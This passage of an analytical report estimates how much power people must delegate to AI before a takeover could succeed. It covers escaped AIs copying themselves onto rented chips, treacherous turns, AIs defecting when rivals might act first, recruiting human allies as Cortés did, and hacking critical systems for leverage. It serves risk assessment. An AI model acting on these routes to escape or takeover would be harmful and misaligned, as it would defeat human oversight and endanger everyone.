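This objection mostly supports the idea that human-level AI needs years of adoption before it becomes dangerous, since the copies gain power only as fast as organisations can absorb them. It applies less to copies working for themselves on a company's servers, which wouldn't need customers or a regulator's approval. They would still need to organise themselves, though, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in each other's way with only about 700 of them.

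AIs from rival developers also might not act together. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate with one another, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That is true, but it assumes the coordination that is in doubt. He mentions that AIs could email each other, but being able to communicate doesn't mean they would cooperate. The cooperation seen in July 2026 was mostly between copies of one model. Developers copy designs that work, so rival AIs may turn out to be quite alike, but Carlsmith notes that even copies of one model wouldn't necessarily ally with each other.

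With rival AIs, some countries might also lose control of their AIs while others don't. When an audience member asked Christiano whether AIs might take over a single country first, he said he would be surprised, because systems that had seen small attempts fail would learn not to make them. If AIs did take over one country, the others could still try to remove them, and would have had an unmistakable warning.

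Human-level planners would also make the kinds of mistakes humans make. If a million systems were in on a plot, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, there would be about a 37% chance that none of them did. Copies of one model wouldn't make mistakes independently, though. They might all avoid a mistake or all make it, and a mistake they all made would be easy to notice. Christiano's scenario avoids most of this problem because each AI does its job well until it sees a chance, so there is no plot to discover.

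Early mistakes might even teach AIs to be more careful. When people catch an AI misbehaving, they can train it not to. Christiano warns that this training might teach the AI to stop misbehaving or only to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people catch. He says it is unclear which would happen, and the two would look the same for a long time.

There is some evidence on whether AI systems could wait like this. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that theories of loss of control rely on. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had results that would carry over to the real world. Strategic deception had the most evidence behind it, and they rated it "weakly plausible". They rated situational awareness, a model's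 knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, "weakly implausible". An AI waiting for an opportunity would need both. But the models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of the studies scored well on carrying over to the real world, so the ratings are a poor guide to what a human-level system could do.

### The "dry tinder" objection

The most serious challenge to the claim that human-level AI needs deep embedding is Karnofsky's own reason for doubting it. Even if people were cautious and allowed human-level AI to use only a tiny part of the world's computing power, anyone who could buy or rent a lot of computers could create a lot of AIs, a situation Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit a few people, make money and rent more servers.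 From outside, this might look like a few people renting computers to run trading strategies.

The AI in this story is no smarter than a person, and its owners have given it almost no power. If the story is right, a human-level AI could need almost no delegated power to take over wherever there is plenty of spare computing capacity. Keeping AI out of the economy would then not remove the danger, and might increase it, because an escaped AI would have little competition for servers.

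An escaped AI would also have little competition for work in an economy with few AI workers. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do a comparable task for $1 to $10. An escaped AI that charged slightly less than a human could earn several times its running costs and spend the difference on running more copies of itself. In an economy full of AI workers, competition would push the price down towards the running cost, leaving the AI much less money for more copies.

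An AI that started with ten copies and doubled them every month would still need about 17 months to reach a million. Each doubling would require more accounts, payments and servers, any of which could expose it. A million copies on rented servers could also be shut down, so they would need the same kind of headquarters as the AIs in Karnofsky's main scenario. Human-level AI might take over this way without much delegated power, but it would still have to gather a great deal of power for itself.

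A shortage of chips is not the problem with the objection. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip, used here as the unit) by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total. OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would have needed about 480,000 H100s, or roughly one chip for every 15 workers. At the same ratio, all the chips then running could support about 230 million workers, although this figure is as uncertain as the original estimate. A million workers would need nearly 70,000 chips, which is less than half a percent of the world's supply but about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 1, a very large data centre that xAI built in Memphis.

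However, these chips are already in use. Supply was tight in the first months of 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30%. An escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers or steal capacity that owners wanted for other uses. Ownership is also concentrated. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta has about a tenth. A few large owners could check who their customers were and cut off an escaped AI. Outsiders would have more trouble identifying one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers use, but it leaves out the many smaller users, which would include an escaped AI.

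Today's shortage exists because companies are running as much AI as they can, which is the opposite of Shulman's scenario. If governments restricted what people could run on the chips but not the chips themselves, owners would have spare capacity and look for customers. If governments limited chip production, there would be less to rent. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules that keep AI out of jobs than against rules that keep computers scarce.

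The best models are currently too large to run on most of the world's other computers. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to produce each token. At one byte per parameter, that is 50 to 300 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary office computer has. An escaped AI of that size would need specialised servers, which are easier to keep track of than laptops.

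Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which makes it harder to keep human-level AI scarce. If the gap stayed that small, then even if a company built human-level AI and guarded it perfectly, anyone with enough chips could run something similar within a year. An AI with public weights could also download a copy of itself instead of stealing one from its developer. But everyone else could download it too, so AI would no longer be scarce. The escaped AI would soon be competing for chips with many others, some of them working for the people trying to catch it.

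AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations covering the steps an AI would need to complete to copy itself and survive: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

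The models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay installed. That weakness would hurt an escaped AI that needs to grow for months unnoticed. The money results may also overstate the models' abilities, because AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for money on the real internet, it didn't find enough to pay for a phone number. AISI says a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously.

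Some models have since completed the whole sequence in experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), and all of those models are publicly available. The paper distinguishes the threat of a person deliberately releasing a self-copying AI from that of an AI escaping on its own initiative, which faces additional barriers. Uuk and colleagues had rated autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. The newer experiments weaken the case that models can't replicate autonomously, but they don't show that a copy could survive for months while companies and governments were looking for it. Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody could test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking irresponsible risks.

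Whether low embedding protects people from human-level AI therefore depends mostly on who can get access to chips. Suppose a government keeps human-level AI out of most jobs but lets anyone with a bank account rent thousands of chips without asking what they are for. A system that escaped or was deliberately released might then build up, in a year or two, the population of AIs that the government had tried to prevent, and official adoption figures would not include it.

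Low embedding protects much better if spare chips are rare and chip owners know who their customers are. An escaped AI could still steal a few servers, but it would probably stay small. People who didn't depend on AI could switch off anything suspicious with little disruption. Data centres running huge numbers of human-level AIs would also stand out more in a country that allowed very few such AIs than in one that already had a hundred million at work.

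This protection would weaken as models became cheaper to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheaper, more accessible hardware. If a human-level model could run on an ordinary laptop, it could potentially spread to most of the computers in the world, and checking a few large chip owners would no longer be enough.

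## How the required delegation falls as capability rises

The arguments about human-level AI and superintelligence don't show how required delegation falls between the two. It could fall gradually as systems improve, or stay high for years and then drop sharply.

A simple model can illustrate what would determine how the required delegation falls as capability rises. It was made for this report and is not a forecast. All its inputs are invented, and it adds up money, machines, weapons and official positions as if they were measured in the same unit.

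### A small model

Call all the power in the world 1. People have delegated a share *e* of it to AI systems. When a takeover attempt begins, a fraction *q* of that delegated power turns against people, who cannot stop it. The AIs then hold

x = q·e

and the rest counts for the human side. That includes AI systems that stay loyal and systems that people manage to switch off.

The AIs can also get hold of things nobody gave them (acquired access, for instance by hacking). Suppose they can seize a share *a* of whatever they don't already hold. Their total is

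s = x + a(1 − x)

Finally, each unit of power is worth *m* times as much in their hands as in human hands, because they use it faster or better. They win if m·s is at least 1 − s, which means that s has to reach 1/(1 + m). Solving for x gives the share that must defect:

x = (1/(1 + m) − a) / (1 − a)

or zero if that comes out negative. The required delegation is this x divided by q. More capable systems should have both a higher m and a higher a, so capability pushes the requirement down in two ways.

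AIs that use power exactly as well as people do (m = 1) and can seize a twentieth of the power not delegated to them (a = 0.05) need to be delegated x = 0.47, nearly half of all power. With m = 3 and a = 0.10, they need 0.17. With m = 9 and a = 0.10, they need no delegated power, because the tenth they can seize is enough to win.

The required delegation x falls smoothly as m rises. With a held at 0.10, x goes from 0.44 at m = 1 to 0.26 at m = 2, 0.17 at m = 3, 0.11 at m = 4 and 0.05 at m = 6, and reaches zero at m = 9. AIs at m = 9 are only slightly more capable than AIs at m = 8.9, which still need a little delegation.

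The required delegation falls to zero when a reaches 1/(1 + m), so the less power the AIs can seize for themselves, the better they have to be at using it. If they can seize a twentieth of the world's power, m has to be 19, and if they can seize only a hundredth, it has to be 99. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how large a and m would be. Timothy B. Lee's point about factory permits and suspicious local officials is a reason to think a would stay small. Someone who expects a compact weapon that no army can counter thinks m would be so large that a small a hardly matters.

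The results so far assume that every AI defects and none can be stopped. If only half of the delegated power defects (q = 0.5), people must have delegated twice as much for a takeover to succeed: 0.95 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. At m = 3, halving q has exactly the same effect as cutting m to 1.5. Doubts about correlated defection therefore matter, because human-level AIs in the first case cannot win if q is below 0.47, even if they run everything.

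### Lanchester's laws

The winning condition above treats strength as amount times quality. Whether that is right depends on how a conflict works, and military analysts have argued about it for a century. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) briefly describes them.

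Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let r and g be the number of enemies that one unit destroys in a unit of time. If every unit can find and fire on an enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −g·G and dG/dt = −r·R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that r·R² − g·G² stays the same throughout the battle. Only one side can reach zero, so the side with the larger product at the start wins, which makes strength equal to quality times the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because an extra soldier both adds to his own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over one more target.

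In MacKay's example, the reds are twice as numerous and the greens three times as effective. If strength is effectiveness times numbers squared, the reds have 1 × 2² = 4 and the greens 3 × 1² = 3, so the reds win with half their force still standing. If the armies fought hand to hand, so that each soldier could meet only one enemy at a time, strength would be effectiveness times numbers, and the greens would win by 3 to 2. This is Lanchester's linear law, which the small model used implicitly.

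Under the square law, the AIs win when m·s² is at least (1 − s)², so s must be at least 1/(1 + √m). The table gives the required delegation under both laws.

| Case | Linear law, all defect | Linear law, half defect | Square law, all defect | Square law, half defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m = 1, a = 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| m = 3, a = 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| m = 9, a = 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

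Under the square law, AIs nine times as effective as people need as much delegated power as AIs three times as effective need under the linear law. With a at 0.10, the requirement falls to zero at m = 81 under the square law and at m = 9 under the linear law. The choice of law makes no difference for AIs that are as good as people and little difference for AIs thousands of times better. It matters for AIs in between, which would probably arrive before the far more capable ones.

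Real battles don't settle which law to use. The American landing on Iwo Jima gives the square law its strongest support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law fits the battle with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. But the linear law scores 0.90 on the same battle, so a good fit is weak evidence for either law. The basic laws fail at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. MacKay expects poor fits, because the battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements rather than one continuous fight. He also reports that the best-fitting exponents vary so widely between battles that such models are little use for predicting any particular one. One analysis of a range of battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7, which is below even the linear law. Under that rule, the middle case needs only 0.08.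 So for systems three times as effective as people, the evidence from past battles is consistent with anything between 0.08 and 0.30, even assuming that a takeover resembles a battle.

There is some reason to prefer the linear law at the top of the capability range. MacKay considers a small force of vastly more effective units facing a huge one. Early on, the small force has targets everywhere, while most of the large force can't engage. The fight is then closer to a linear-law battle, and the small force can win at least the opening stages of a fight it should lose under the square law. One superintelligence against eight billion people is in a similar position, unlike a hundred million human-level copies spread through every office and warehouse.

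The square law also implies that splitting an army into N parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N. If the greens in MacKay's example fight two equal halves of the red force one after the other, the greens win with nearly 60% of their force left. In the small model at m = 3, the AIs' requirement falls from 0.30 to 0.17 if people respond as three separate blocs, each beaten before the next joins in. It rises to 0.44 if the AIs instead fight in three separate waves. A world whose governments don't tell each other about incidents is therefore easier to take over than you would expect from its total strength.

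### How large a share is enough

The model assumes that AIs must outweigh everyone else combined to take over, but it is disputed whether a real takeover requires this. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven published scenarios by how fast AI improves, how many AIs take part and what the AIs want. The debate around that work has produced two opposing intuitions.

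The economic intuition is that anyone trying to take over the world will face opposition from all of it, and so would need a large share of world output, military power, or the computers that run AI before they could hope to win. A single AI project could get that far only if somebody concentrated extraordinary resources on it or its abilities jumped suddenly. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes much the same view, which it calls simplistic, that an AI starting in a laboratory with hardly any money would need something like god-like intelligence to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

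Small groups appear to have taken over large places without being stronger than them. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who warns that he is not a historian, examines three cases from the early sixteenth century. The most famous is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. (Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives six hundred, with sixteen horses and ten cannon.) Kokotajlo estimates that this was about a thousandth of the number of troops in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. To win a straight fight at those odds, each Spaniard would have had to be worth a thousand defenders under the linear law, or a million under the square law. Steel and horses gave the Spaniards a real advantage, but a far smaller one than either law would require.

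Cortés instead acquired power. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a while. He defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and took the survivors into his army. After the Aztecs drove him out of the city, he came back with local allies. He could find allies because, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Aztecs made war on their neighbours for captives and took tribute from the peoples they conquered. By Kokotajlo's figures, the final assault in 1521 involved about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

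The Spaniards were about 1% of the army that won, and that army may well have been as big as the one it beat. This shows that a side can become strong very quickly by using other people's strength, not that a weak side can beat a much stronger one. In the model's terms, Cortés began with an x of almost zero and an enormous a. The other two cases are similar. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire, which was in the middle of a civil war, and like Cortés, he captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He also depended on local allies, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

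Readers objected that disease explains much of the conquerors' success in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, that it arrived after he had already made much progress, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. That reply seems fair for the Portuguese case but weaker for Mexico, where the epidemic spread chaos that an ambitious outsider could exploit. Another reader asked why we don't see such takeovers today, and suggested among other reasons that a leading country might punish anyone who tried. This objection seems stronger to me, because Tlaxcala could join Cortés without worrying about how the rest of the world would respond.

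People also cite Adolf Hitler, who controlled a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 and, twenty years later, enough to help cause tens of millions of deaths. But he lost the war, so his strategic advantage was major rather than decisive, and nobody has ever had a decisive advantage over the whole world. He also gained much of his power by being appointed to office, which would count as delegation in the case of an AI.

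The economic and historical intuitions are compatible because they are about different moments. The economic one is about how much power a side must hold when the fighting is decided, which the conquistadors don't really contradict, and the historical one is about how little a side can hold when it starts. Required delegation depends on the starting point, so the historical cases do weaken the claim that human-level AI would need to be deeply embedded. If AIs no more effective than people (m = 1) could win over 40% of the power they didn't already hold, the required delegation would be 0.17 rather than 0.47. Winning over that much would take persuasion and diplomacy, and the evidence so far on whether agents can recruit strangers is not impressive.

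### When an attempt would come

An AI might attempt a takeover before or after the point where it would succeed. An AI planning a treacherous turn, with plenty of time and no competitors, would wait until it was sure of winning.

Sotala points out that competitors change this. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

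The risk that a rival acts first can make it rational for an AI to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI's chance of success rises from zero by five percentage points a month, reaching 100% after 20 months, and each month there is a 10% chance that a rival acts first and ruins its chances. If the AI plans to strike in month t, its overall chance of success is 0.05t × 0.9ᵗ. This is highest at nine or ten months, when the attempt itself has a 45–50% chance of succeeding. If the monthly risk from rivals is 20%, the best time is month four or five, when the attempt has only a 20–25% chance.

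In the extreme version, which Sotala calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many developers build systems that are neither aligned with human values nor enormously capable. Each system reasons that another might be more capable, and defects despite poor odds because waiting would make them worse. Society then gets hit by one out-of-control system after another, and some do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. This could happen well below the level of embedding at which a takeover would work.

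An AI might also defect without trying to take over. Sotala suggests that it could aim to gain some autonomy, or to become able to resist a more powerful AI's takeover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions that an AI could also hack into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage. Such attempts need much less power than a takeover.

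Conversely, an AI that could win might not try. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that an advanced system would be misaligned and vastly stronger than people, but argues that this does not guarantee catastrophe. It considers four progressively worse situations: people can impose credible sanctions on the AI; they can't, but the AI has to compete with rivals for what humans produce; it has no rivals; and it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Here rivals may restrain the AI, whereas in Sotala's case they are the reason to attack. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether the rivals are competing for something people make or for control of everything.

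### What the model leaves out

A single m averages over an AI's skills, which may be as uneven as those of today's AIs. It might be better to work out how much delegation each route to power would require and then look at the lowest requirement.

Lanchester's equations also leave out surprise. They describe armies that wear each other down, and they don't apply to an attack that lands before anyone can return fire. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts human coups, which meet resistance and have trouble coordinating, with an entrenched AI that could act in many domains at once. If the opening attack disabled half of the human side's power, the effect would be the same as doubling m, which for AIs at m = 1 would lower the requirement from 0.47 to 0.30.

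The model also assumes that people regain full use of any system they switch off. This is generous to people, because a power grid may not work once its AI operators are shut down. If the functions people shut down were instead useless to both sides, human-level AIs, half of which defect, would need to run 64% of everything to make a takeover possible, rather than 95%. Dependence on AI therefore helps the AIs that defect, even when people shut down the rest in time.

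The model doesn't handle human allies well. It counts each unit of power the AIs seize as m units, but a human general who sides with them doesn't become more capable. MacKay shows that under the square law, the strength of a mixed force depends on its total numbers and the average quality of its members. By that rule, AIs that held 5% of all power at m = 9 would still need human allies with another 37%. Under the linear law, they would need allies with 25%. Both figures are large, but an AI that had turned half a country against the other half might find allies without much trouble, as Cortés did.

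The most important omission is probably the defenders' own AI. The model treats a loyal AI system as worth no more than the people it works for. If loyal systems were as effective as the ones that defect, and people kept them running, the middle case with half defecting would require a delegated share of 0.67 instead of 0.33. Loyal systems could also find and close the security holes that attackers rely on, which would lower a. At m = 9, cutting a from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the requirement from zero to 0.05. But these systems would need deep access to the networks they protect, and that access would count towards x if they defected.

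## Why capability and adoption tend to rise together

The model in the previous section has separate inputs for how much power people have delegated to AI and how well the AI uses and acquires power, but in practice these affect each other. People give AI systems more to do as the systems improve, and AI companies pay for better systems partly with revenue from current ones. If capability and delegation rose in lockstep, a superintelligence could never arrive in a world that hardly used AI, so it wouldn't matter much that it might need almost no delegated power to take over.

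Capability and adoption can diverge to some extent. Shops and publishers in the United States can buy the same AI models, but according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector were using AI in early May 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. Researchers disagree about whether capability and adoption could diverge enough to matter for a takeover.

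### Why people might hand power to the best system

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the main argument that they couldn't. MIRI is trying to persuade the world to stop developing superintelligence, but the essay expresses its author's views, not necessarily the institute's.

Safety researchers used to debate how tightly developers would confine their strongest systems, and some assumed that nobody would be reckless enough to give one access to the open internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code with little oversight, and engineers rush to connect each new release to every tool and database they have. They do this because it is profitable. In 2016, Google used AI from DeepMind to cut the energy it needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once companies can make such savings, they come to expect them and build on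 them, much as architects assume that a building will have electricity.

People also want the best AI they can afford, and they switch when a better one comes out. Switching used to mean rebuilding software and converting old data by hand, but AI now does much of that work. Each major developer is trying to build a single system that does everything better than any person or any other AI. If one of them succeeds, people will connect its system to more things than any other. So by the time some system is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably already be running many parts of the economy, and people will have put it there willingly. (The essay adds that they would then struggle to agree on switching it off.)

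The essay compares two investment firms that use equally good AIs to guide their day trading. The careful firm has a team study each recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain the recommendation and, if the explanation isn't clear, studies the AI's code and runs simulations. The trusting firm does whatever its AI recommends. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the trusting firm will earn much more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The careful firm's team would also understand less and less as the AI improved, as in Christiano's account.

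The pressure this puts on the careful firm depends on how often trusting an AI leads to large losses. Suppose the careful firm makes 50 trades a day, the trusting firm makes 1,000, and each trade earns $100 on average. Over 250 trading days, the trusting firm earns $23.75 million more. A single failure as costly as Knight Capital's, which lost $440 million, would wipe out more than 18 years of that advantage. So a firm has good reason to check an AI that fails expensively every few years, but much less reason to check one that never seems to fail. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would avoid such failures. Each firm would also bear only a tiny part of the harm from a takeover, so an owner who suspected the danger would still gain little by slowing down alone.

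The argument is weaker for models that haven't been released. Developers test a new model before they sell it, so the most capable system is often one that no customer can use yet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. A system might be able to threaten humanity during those weeks of testing, before it runs anything in the wider economy.

But fitting AI into a function, though slow, only has to be done once. A bank that has spent three years fitting an AI into its payment checks can replace it with a better one through a software update. A sudden jump in capability could therefore reach many functions that people had handed to much weaker systems, unless they reviewed the AI's permissions at each upgrade, as Stix and colleagues recommend.

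### Why adoption might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products, deciding to use a product, and changing work, law and habits so that people benefit from it. Invention can be very fast without the other steps speeding up much. Electricity's benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

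Adoption has been especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most of these applications still used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that a complicated model can pass its tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs during testing had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

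Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They think people can still stop very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe, by limiting what each system can reach, auditing it, and building in automatic cut-offs like those regulators imposed on stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. This is also their answer to the trading example, because a firm can control an AI without approving every trade.

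In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to reward caution. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, and that a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones.

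This is a good reason to expect companies to reject AI that is careless or takes instructions too literally. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's treacherous turn, since an AI planning one would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that people can use AI to detect it. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so we can't use it to predict how soon armies will depend on AI, which matters a great deal for a takeover.

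On the MIRI argument, people will connect each stronger system to important functions as soon as it appears, and organisations that insist on understanding their AI will lose to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, instead expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They say a breakthrough in capabilities shouldn't change anyone's mind about this, because they expect the effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly.

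If they are right about the pace, it would be a long time before human-level AI could run most of the economy, so a takeover by human-level systems would be decades away. Slow adoption would not give the same protection against a system that needs almost no delegated power. They reply that superintelligence, as usually described, is not a coherent idea, so a reader who doubts this has less reason to be reassured by the rest of their argument.

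### Where both stood in late 2026

Capability has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra and its earlier tables, the score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. The index therefore rose 24 points in the first 29 months and 17 points in the next 13.

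METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's January 2026 table put GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours, before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show how much better the newest models are.

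Adoption has risen more slowly. The Census Bureau asks a sample of US businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the share as 17.3% in mid-November 2025, about 22% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It was 25.0% at the start of November, after the question changed.

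Changes in a survey's wording can affect measured AI adoption more than changes in the economy do. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Simon Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the bureau's question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about AI used in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% of firms that size said yes. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". That seems to have made little difference, since the share of all firms saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then recovered.

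Between November 2025 and October 2026, the Census figure rose by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. If METR's time horizon kept doubling roughly every four months, the rate Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), it would grow about 500-fold over the same three years, from 16 hours to around four years of full-time work. Both projections are crude, and adoption often speeds up before it levels off, but they show how far capability could outpace adoption if neither trend changed.

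Surveys that ask different people get very different figures for adoption:

- *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI over the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when it counted firms in proportion to their staff.
- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025.
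- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI.
- The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, who are not typical owners.

Most of this use is shallow. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the pace of change. The Goldman Sachs survey also gives some support to the MIRI argument about the direction of change. Among the businesses that used AI, the share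 using it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, and 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it. These surveys do not show how often the AI makes the decision itself.

### AI companies as an exception

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor list several things that slow the spread of a new capability, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. All of these are weaker obstacles for an AI company using its own model. Its staff don't have to wait for a product, can rearrange their work around the model, and need no regulator's approval to let it write an experiment. Errors also usually do little harm, because automatic tests catch many of them and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone.

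Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work, so the exact figure should be read with some caution. Even so, this is a much bigger change in six months than any survey has found in the wider economy. The change would not show in the Census figures, which count an AI company as one firm.

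AI research is a small part of the economy, but it is the part that determines how capable the next systems are. Cotra has a set of milestones for how far AI has taken over a sector, in a post on Planned Obsolescence. Let Y be the sector's output now, A its output if all the people stopped work, and H its output if all the AI systems or machines did. The milestones are:

- adequacy, when A is above zero, so the machines can make some progress alone
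- parity, when A is greater than H, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people
- supremacy, when A is greater than Y, so output would rise if the people left

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but no tractor would plant anything without people, so A is still zero. Chess is well past supremacy, because a person who tries to help a computer can only make it play worse.

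When Cotra wrote the post, she didn't think AI research had reached adequacy. She expected that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she admitted this wasn't obvious. Anthropic's 26% doesn't settle the question, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still achieve nothing without people to direct it. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. At parity, millions of AI researchers would do work that thousands of people do today.

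Cotra then applies the same milestones to AI production, which includes chip factories, the equipment they use, and power plants. AIs that had reached supremacy in research could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and making enough machines for it to operate. She thinks that by the time AIs reached supremacy in production, well after becoming self-sufficient, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AIs could take over trivially if they wanted to.

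In her sequence, AIs first become deeply embedded in one small sector, then their capability jumps, and only then do they become deeply embedded in the physical economy. By the time people began to delegate power to AIs on a large scale, the AIs might already need very little of it to take over.

### How long AI would stay at human level

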